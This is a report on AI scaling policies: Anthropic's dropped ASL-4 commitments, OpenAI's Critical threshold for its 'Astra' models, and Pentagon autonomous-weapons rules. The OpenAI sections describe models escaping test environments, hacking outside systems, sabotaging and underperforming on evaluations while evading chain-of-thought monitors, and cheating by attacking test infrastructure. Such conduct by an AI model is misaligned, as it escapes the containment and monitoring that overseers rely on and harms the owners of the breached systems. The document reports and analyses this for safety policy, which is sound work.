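In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to describe the abilities that called for ASL-4, and to design tests for early signs of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It tied this deadline to a commitment to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy, which it was adopting "unilaterally".

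Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The warning level was set a factor of six below the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning level at one test and grow fourfold before the next, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. If a model reached the warning level, Anthropic would pause unless the safeguards were ready, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

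The company also made an early guess that ASL-4 would require models to be prohibitively costly for a state to steal, even if many employees and the model itself helped. Anthropic expected this to take new research and "multiple years of advance planning".

| Version | What Anthropic promised about ASL-4 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Define the abilities that call for ASL-4, with tests for early signs of them | Before first training an ASL-3 model |
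| 2.0 (October 2024) | Add the "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds and check models against them | Before releasing a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Describe the ASL-4 safeguards in "a future update" (the thresholds now have names) | Before training or releasing a model that crosses an ASL-4 threshold |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The same | The same |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Nothing | None |

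Version 2.0 loosened some of the policy's requirements. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science too immature to support a precise number, and it replaced its promise to plan its finances around a pause with a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about one. But the promise about ASL-4 still applied. Anthropic could not release a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards until it had defined the ASL-4 thresholds and checked the model against them.

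In March 2025, Anthropic named two abilities that would call for ASL-4 protections: substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons of mass destruction, and dramatically speeding up AI progress. It put off defining the protections themselves. In the same update, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to have tests for each level ready by the time it reached the level below. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and committed instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

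The old deadline would have fallen about two months later, when Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company didn't break its written promise, because it had already changed the promise publicly, and it had kept part of it by naming the two thresholds. Its explanation is reasonable, since a model's skills in biology and AI research may not improve at the same rate. But that is a reason to set a separate deadline for each ability, and it doesn't explain why the tests no longer needed any deadline.

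Anthropic also narrowed the security requirement for a level it had already defined. Version 2.0 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect the month the company activated ASL-3, excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic made it just as the requirement was about to take effect.

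### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. It still uses "ASL-3" to name protections it already has, but it no longer plans a series of future levels, because it found listing controls for models that don't exist yet "overly rigid". It also removed the language implying that it would stop if it could not keep the risks from its models acceptable. Stronger safeguards now appear only as recommendations to the whole industry.

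The revision changed the requirements for models able to replace human AI researchers, as well as the label. GovAI explains that under the old policy, once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 has a single, much higher threshold for AI research, and even for models that reach it, a strong argument for safety is only a recommendation.

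In exchange, Anthropic took on two new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress. Anthropic's first goals included "moonshot" research on security and a way of attacking its own systems that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them.

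The later versions made smaller changes. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. In July, it clarified its threshold for automated research, which is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration and "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other growing obstacles kept overall progress no faster than before.

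### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a company relax a commitment, usually if its rivals do not match it. The idea was part of scaling policies from the beginning. METR's 2023 introduction to these policies, quoted in Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and the developer had tried every other way to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

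Anthropic's first clause, in version 1.0, was much narrower. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case as publicly as possible.

A footnote in version 2.0 brought the clause closer to METR's, and an ordinary competitor could now trigger it. If another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

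Version 3.0 doesn't need such a clause because it no longer binds Anthropic to the stronger safeguards. It instead sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will match them. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt it, though not necessarily by delaying.

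Under version 2.0, uncertainty about competitors kept Anthropic's rules in place, because it had to find that a competitor was behaving dangerously before it could relax them. Now a duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has evidence that its competitors are far behind or that they are safe. Companies can rarely see one another's internal work, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In that case, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

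### Why Anthropic gave up the higher levels

Anthropic said three problems together made the old policy unworkable. The evidence about dangerous abilities was ambiguous, as the company had found with biological weapons. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to provide the safeguards at higher levels.

The last two problems invalidated the assumption behind leaving ASL-4 undefined. In 2023, Anthropic already suspected that it could not protect its models from states on its own. It hoped that by the time it had to do so, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help. It could still have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 with easy requirements, but it decided that this would violate the spirit of the policy.

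Anthropic illustrates how hard the requirements were by citing the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". The example doesn't quite fit, because GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's SL4, one step lower. SL4 is also roughly what Anthropic now recommends to the industry for automated research. SL4 may be achievable even if SL5 is not, although the old policy did warn that automated research might need more than ASL-4.

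Karnofsky makes the better argument that Anthropic might not have enough time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the models against state-backed attackers that quickly without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone.

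He also says staff knew that if they declared a model over one of these thresholds, the policy would call for a pause that could badly damage the company and, he thought, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, and he gives no example of one. But if he is right about the pressure, requiring a more severe response makes a company less reliable at judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

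Karnofsky's remedy is to set targets that are ambitious but achievable. He says he would run a five-kilometre race faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record. Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers, turned out to be that kind of target. ASL-3 security worked less well because staff interpreted it in two ways. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had in mind a lower standard, which the company probably met without much of the extra work.

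The ASL-4 targets were not close to achievable. The people who proposed them had asked what would make the risk low, but had left open whether anyone could do it. When Anthropic tried to prepare for ASL-4, Karnofsky thought it could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He takes some of the blame because he had assumed in 2023 that companies would object to targets they couldn't meet, and that if powerful AI arrived early and without regulation, people would eventually "figure something out".

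He considered waiting until the last moment to change the policy, in case the ambitious safeguards worked out. He decided against it because the old targets were distorting the company's work every day and employees could not follow two incompatible plans at once. A last-minute change would also look more like giving in to a race, and the last moment might come soon. He did not expect invoking the escape clause to alarm anyone, and thought other developers would learn from it that a company could scrap its commitments when they became inconvenient.

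Even so, the rewrite was slow. Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025, a month before Anthropic promised to describe the ASL-4 safeguards in a future update.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

As Karnofsky stresses, Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy. He also concedes that the company gave people the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself to the policy. Critics complain that employees went further and told people that it had.

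*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay from April 2026, reprints an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company. Someone had objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that he was disappointed by "exceedingly lazy takes". He cited, among other evidence, Anthropic's commitment that by the time it reached ASL-3 it would develop the conditions that would halt scaling after ASL-3. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 2.1. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the policy as it stood, not predicting that it would never change.

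Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he compares Hubinger's defence to that of a website that promises a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison is a little harsh, because Anthropic announced its change before any model had clearly crossed the higher thresholds. But the assurances were misleading, because people who asked whether the company would really stop got an answer about what the document said.

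Habryka had also predicted the outcome, telling Anthropic employees that they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers and that people should expect the company to change the ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. By his account, nearly all dismissed this, and many advised him to defer to the company's security expert. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, had called the whole policy empty.

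Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka thinks it was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company that breaks a promise should still lose trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* agrees, and credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance. It treats stands that a company takes now, such as Anthropic's in its dispute with the Pentagon, as more trustworthy than promises to take one later. Sam Bowman of Anthropic answers that the company misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026, and that the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can check more of them.

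In their GovAI assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund write that their initial reaction was rather negative but later softened. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that Anthropic won't achieve the same effect by calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release. But they never thought a pause was likely. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the commitment and then used its escape clause, or dropped the commitment openly. They prefer the open change because the escape clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the danger.

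They also suggest commitments that would have been easy to add, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain level. Commitments like these offer an option between a mandatory pause and no fixed consequence. If crossing a threshold automatically led to a board vote, staff would have much less reason to deny that a model had crossed it. Anthropic adopted a similar requirement for one situation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers are creating anyway.

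Events since February partly support Karnofsky's claim that honest reporting is easier when the conclusions don't carry a heavy penalty. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of one risk and disclosed the long gap in its filters. Neither admission required it to slow down, which is presumably part of why it could make them.

### What Anthropic achieved and what it left undone

ASL-3 is the best evidence that a promise made in advance can change what a company does. Good research was far from enough to put filters on questions about weapons. Engineers had to build the filters into products and keep them cheap to run, staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the policy, because it made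 resistance to jailbreaks a goal that every department knew about. He is less certain that the goal deserved so much effort.

People still dispute how strong the protection is. Habryka estimated that anyone could get past any model's safeguards with about ten hours of work. Other commenters pointed out that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover at the time. The team behind that example later got past the biological filters too, after around 40 hours of work, and Anthropic fixed the weakness once they reported it. Someone planning a biological attack could spare 40 hours, but would also have to avoid detection during the failed attempts.

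Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work, but that work concentrated on preventing theft of the model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

GovAI counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting such a policy. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also drew on these frameworks, but mostly for the idea that companies should have a policy. Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions.

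Anthropic carried out ASL-3, which it had defined, but abandoned ASL-4, which it had not. Defining ASL-4 in 2023 might not have saved it, because Anthropic defined ASL-3 when that level was close and fairly well understood, which also made it easier to achieve. Anthropic still changed ASL-3's rules on insiders after defining the level.

Leaving the ASL-4 security requirements undefined used up time. In 2023, Anthropic thought that ASL-4 security would take years of planning. By early 2026, it still had not specified that security, and its leaders thought they might need it within two years. If Anthropic had tried to write the requirements earlier, it might have found the problem while there was more time to seek help from governments.

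It might also have corrected a mistaken belief that spread outside the company. Habryka recalls telling people who wanted America to beat China that China would steal the most powerful models. They answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft, so it must be possible. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known that no company could prevent it without drastic measures.

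## OpenAI's Critical threshold in 2026

Like Anthropic, OpenAI did not specify its strictest safeguards in advance, but it did say what should happen if a model needed them before they existed. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, development would continue by default until a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that point until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

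The clause became relevant sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its next large model. It released Astra 27 days later.

### What OpenAI had promised

Under the 2025 framework, a model can reach the Critical level for hacking in two ways. It might find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Or it might plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself. The clause covers development as well as release partly because a model this good at hacking might break out of its training environment.

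OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained an earlier form of the rule. The company promised to develop a model further only if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "high", one level below Critical, but it exempted work that made the model safer. It also wanted "dependable evidence" that the model would not start on Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

In 2023, OpenAI had to have working safeguards by the time a model reached the Critical level. Under the 2025 clause, taken alone, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. Another part of the 2025 framework narrows this difference by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Neither version described what Critical safeguards would be, and the 2025 clause openly allowed OpenAI to write the standard after a model had crossed the threshold.

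In another respect, OpenAI had made the rule stricter. Under the 2023 definition, a model that searched for unknown flaws was Critical only if it could find and exploit them "across all software projects". The 2025 definition requires this only for "many" well-protected systems. Astra might well have fallen short of the older definition, since the evidence OpenAI later published concerned browser software and an operating system. Critics suspect companies of raising their thresholds as models approach them, but OpenAI had lowered this one well before any model came near it.

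OpenAI had also imagined more warning. In a hypothetical example from 2023, its staff forecast that a model will reach Critical hacking ability in six months. The company then stops training the model until it has put safeguards in place and had them checked by outside auditors, if it can find qualified ones. In 2025, OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical.

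### From suspicion to release

The actual warning period was much shorter. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion the company had reached the night before.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded or announced | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical for hacking | Work on Astra that falls short of new security controls stops |
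| 18 August | It had paused some training for two weeks and will broaden its framework | The largest planned training run stays on hold |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient | Some smaller experimental runs stay on hold |
| 3 September | Astra is ready for the public | OpenAI releases it as GPT-6 Astra |

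The evidence that OpenAI published on 1 September was much clearer than Anthropic's evidence on biological weapons. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra took over a computer through a well-protected browser that had only opened a web file. It also gave an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

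A capability threshold works better for hacking than for biology, because testers can run the attack and see whether it works. Someone still had to decide whether a few successes counted as "many" systems, but OpenAI could not easily argue that Astra was harmless.

### Two pauses with different causes

OpenAI slowed down twice that summer, for different reasons. In July, its models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI said in September that it paused training for two weeks after this incident and used the time to harden its training systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that pause to July, before anyone had reported that Astra might be Critical.

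OpenAI disclosed the pause only on 18 August, eleven days after its announcement about Astra, so it looked as if the company was applying the Critical clause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it alongside the framework's commitment to pause at the Critical level. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI would stop training after an embarrassing failure, but not that a capability threshold made it stop.

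The Critical finding had narrower effects, slowing Astra's development without halting it. OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls, and a "significant number" of these tasks were still on hold on 18 August. Some training and testing met the controls and continued. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools.

The hold on the largest training run is harder to attribute to a single cause, because OpenAI cited both the July incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold delayed them more than the model OpenAI was about to sell.

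It would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise by letting some work continue. On 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and it announced a first set of controls the same day. The clause requires a halt only until the standard exists, so a company that writes one quickly hardly has to halt. How much the clause constrains a company therefore depends on how demanding the standard is.

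### What OpenAI specified

By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had described a fairly detailed set of protections:

- Isolation. Code written by models has to run in more tightly closed-off environments. OpenAI designed its networks so that breaking into one part would not be enough to reach the internet or the company's other systems. It also encrypts saved copies of the model.
- Monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work.
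- Resistance to misuse. When testers used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Further filters check what gets past the model.
- Alignment tests. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.
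- Limited access. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it, and says that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

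OpenAI did not publish in advance how well the protections had to work. It had committed in its 2025 framework to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but its August posts described the controls without giving a score that Astra would have to reach. Readers learned that refusing 91.5 percent of requests was good enough only when Astra's result was published. OpenAI also had not said what evidence would allow the large training run to restart, beyond saying that it wanted more evidence of alignment and validated safeguards.

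Astra might have had trouble meeting a pass mark for monitoring if OpenAI had set one. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and Astra had become better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

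OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a fair defence, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the result. But it still released a model on which one of its main safeguards worked less well than before.

### Whether the clause worked

Supporters of scaling policies can point out that OpenAI slowed some of its work and strengthened its safeguards before the release. It also acted when it suspected the danger, without waiting 25 days for confirmation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

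The July incident would probably have led to much of this anyway. The best evidence that the clause made a difference is the controls placed specifically on Astra from 7 August, since Astra had played no part in the incident. Without a definition of Critical to test against, staff might have argued for weeks about whether the new results called for any response.

Sceptics can reply that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and passed its own model. Under the framework, only a committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leaders who make that decision. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI would eventually release the model, although the company had not yet confirmed Astra's level or finished the safeguards. OpenAI later announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released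 the model two days later, so outsiders had almost no time to examine the safeguards once they knew Astra was Critical.

Both accounts fit the record. OpenAI seems to have built better protections, and built them sooner, because it had committed in advance. But Astra was a fairly easy case, because OpenAI could build safeguards it found satisfactory within four weeks. Anthropic gave up its higher levels when it saw that the required security might take years. The events of August don't show what OpenAI would do if its safeguards also took years.

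No outside body appears to have published a full assessment of the August safeguards. OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, which is different from judging whether its protections were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* noted that OpenAI's test environments had failed to contain its agents at least three times in three weeks, and called commercial pressure the real test of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping.

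On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had each broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. The results support OpenAI's judgement that the models are Critical, but they can't show how well the safeguards work.

### Adjusting to rivals

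OpenAI's 2025 framework contains an escape clause that the 2023 version lacked. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the other company has done. It must also judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's, and it must provide information to support that claim.

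The last condition sets a minimum, which Anthropic's 2024 escape clause did not, but the minimum depends on how good the rival's safeguards are. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attackers and a rival's stop 40 percent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 41 percent, if it judged that this would hardly change the overall risk. It might well judge so, because the attackers it let through could have used the rival's model anyway. The condition about overall risk is therefore easiest to satisfy when a dangerous model is already available to everyone.

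This reasoning works better for misuse than for models that cause harm on their own initiative. An attacker needs only one badly guarded model, so a second may add little risk. But if models from two companies escape and break into other people's systems, each does its own damage. A rival's carelessness is therefore no good reason for OpenAI to relax the isolation and monitoring of its own training runs.

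OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards were sufficient without any adjustment, and did not claim to be using the escape clause. However, the framework also lets OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group consider the risk from other companies' models in ordinary judgements about safeguards. Competitors' behaviour could therefore influence a decision without the public acknowledgement that the escape clause requires.

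By autumn, OpenAI was looking for a way to bind its rivals as well. In September, it said it would advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared thresholds and limits, which would change over time, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, called the changing limits a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because the proposal would make developers prove their safeguards first. But until OpenAI specifies the first threshold, its rivals have nothing definite to agree to.

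### After the release

Demand for Astra soon left OpenAI short of computing power. Eight days after the launch, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. The shortage gives an idea of how much revenue OpenAI would have given up by holding Astra back longer. But a pause at that point might have lost OpenAI less revenue than usual, because it could not serve all the customers it already had.

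OpenAI unilaterally stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Its monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. When the pause became public, Condon linked it to a different problem, the company's review of incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites.

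The September breach tested the August safeguards. The monitoring worked, but the isolation had a gap, even though OpenAI had been satisfied enough to restart its largest run three weeks earlier. OpenAI also stopped again without a new threshold requiring it to. Its two broadest pauses of 2026 followed security failures, while the Critical finding led to a partial pause.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

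This counts against the suspicion that a company assessing its own models will always pass them. But OpenAI had less to lose than in August, because it was already selling a very capable model and had a replacement ready about seven weeks later. The bar was also internal, so outsiders could not tell how far short of it the model had fallen.

Academics in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI had made it. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see, and asked for government-led regulation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found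 it peculiar that anyone was debating its release.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates as Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards during research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now reviews a model and its protections at the end of each stage, and the model can't advance until it passes. If a research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system now pauses it automatically, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. In August, staff had up to half an hour to decide whether an alert was real.

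The post may be the closest thing yet to the framework rewrite that *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it declared Astra Critical under the 2025 definition. By early December, it did not appear to have published a new version.

Outsiders may set some of the requirements for how OpenAI contains its agents. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes.

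The next gap in the framework may be harder to fill in four weeks. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, one level below Critical. Under the 2025 definition, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI promised to halt at Critical here too until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it doesn't appear to have published any standard for them. Isolation and filters can stop a model from attacking other people's computers, but they are much less useful when research moves too fast for people to oversee.

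## Autonomous weapons and policies that say "not yet"

Fully autonomous weapons select and engage targets without a person deciding on each attack. Governments began postponing decisions about them roughly a decade before AI companies wrote their first scaling policies, mostly by using qualifiers. The Pentagon promises "appropriate" human judgment, and diplomats agree to work on "an instrument". Anthropic refused to power such weapons because the technology isn't reliable enough "today". People with opposite intentions can accept such wording because someone else will decide later what it forbids.

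### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It bans no type of autonomous weapon, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people believe it bans fully autonomous weapons, a belief that an essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks lists as a myth.

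The phrase dates from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the Pentagon didn't explain "appropriate" then or when it revised the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to resolve the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association pointed out the same omission. An official quoted by the Department of Defense described the update as "a clarification, not a major change", and it did clarify which weapons need a special review.

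Under the Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), "human judgment" does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and then explains how to get one approved. A commander can exercise the judgment earlier, by deciding to send the weapon into a certain area for a certain time. The War on the Rocks essay defends this reading, arguing that talk of keeping a human "in the loop" implies constant supervision, which even existing conventional weapons don't have.

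The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only a target or group of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer sends it to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, but autonomous if the officer sends it to attack any tank of a certain model.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from all three senior officials before formal development and again before troops can use it. In the first review, they check that the design keeps the weapon within the time and area its commander intends, makes it stop or ask for instructions if it can't comply, and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. In the second, they check the results of realistic tests, including tests against an enemy trying to fool the weapon. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. None of the requirements includes a numerical threshold.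 The tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the risk of unintended attacks must fall to "acceptable levels".

Some weapons are exempt from the review, mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks and fire at objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report and explain each waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

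This deferral is unusual because the general question never comes up for decision. Officials decide only when a particular weapon is proposed, and only about that weapon. The United States could therefore acquire a large force of autonomous weapons through a series of individually reasonable approvals, without anyone having decided that it should have such a force.

In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The Pentagon has still disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the review is strict, lenient or unused.

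### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and told it to review the text every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. It supports having one, but argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon. People still picture a drone when they hear the term, although software increasingly determines what a weapon can do.

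An annual review is a much better trigger than "as necessary", because anyone can ask whether it took place. But officials can use a review to loosen a rule as well as tighten it. Trump's memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", so he very likely had loosening in mind.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He feared that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then restrict American access to their bases. That could give an enemy a reason to cause such accidents by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

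A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. But according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill, like the directive, doesn't fully detail what human judgment would look like. Clearer rules would also not be enough if the military didn't follow them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report in which officials told a congressional watchdog that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

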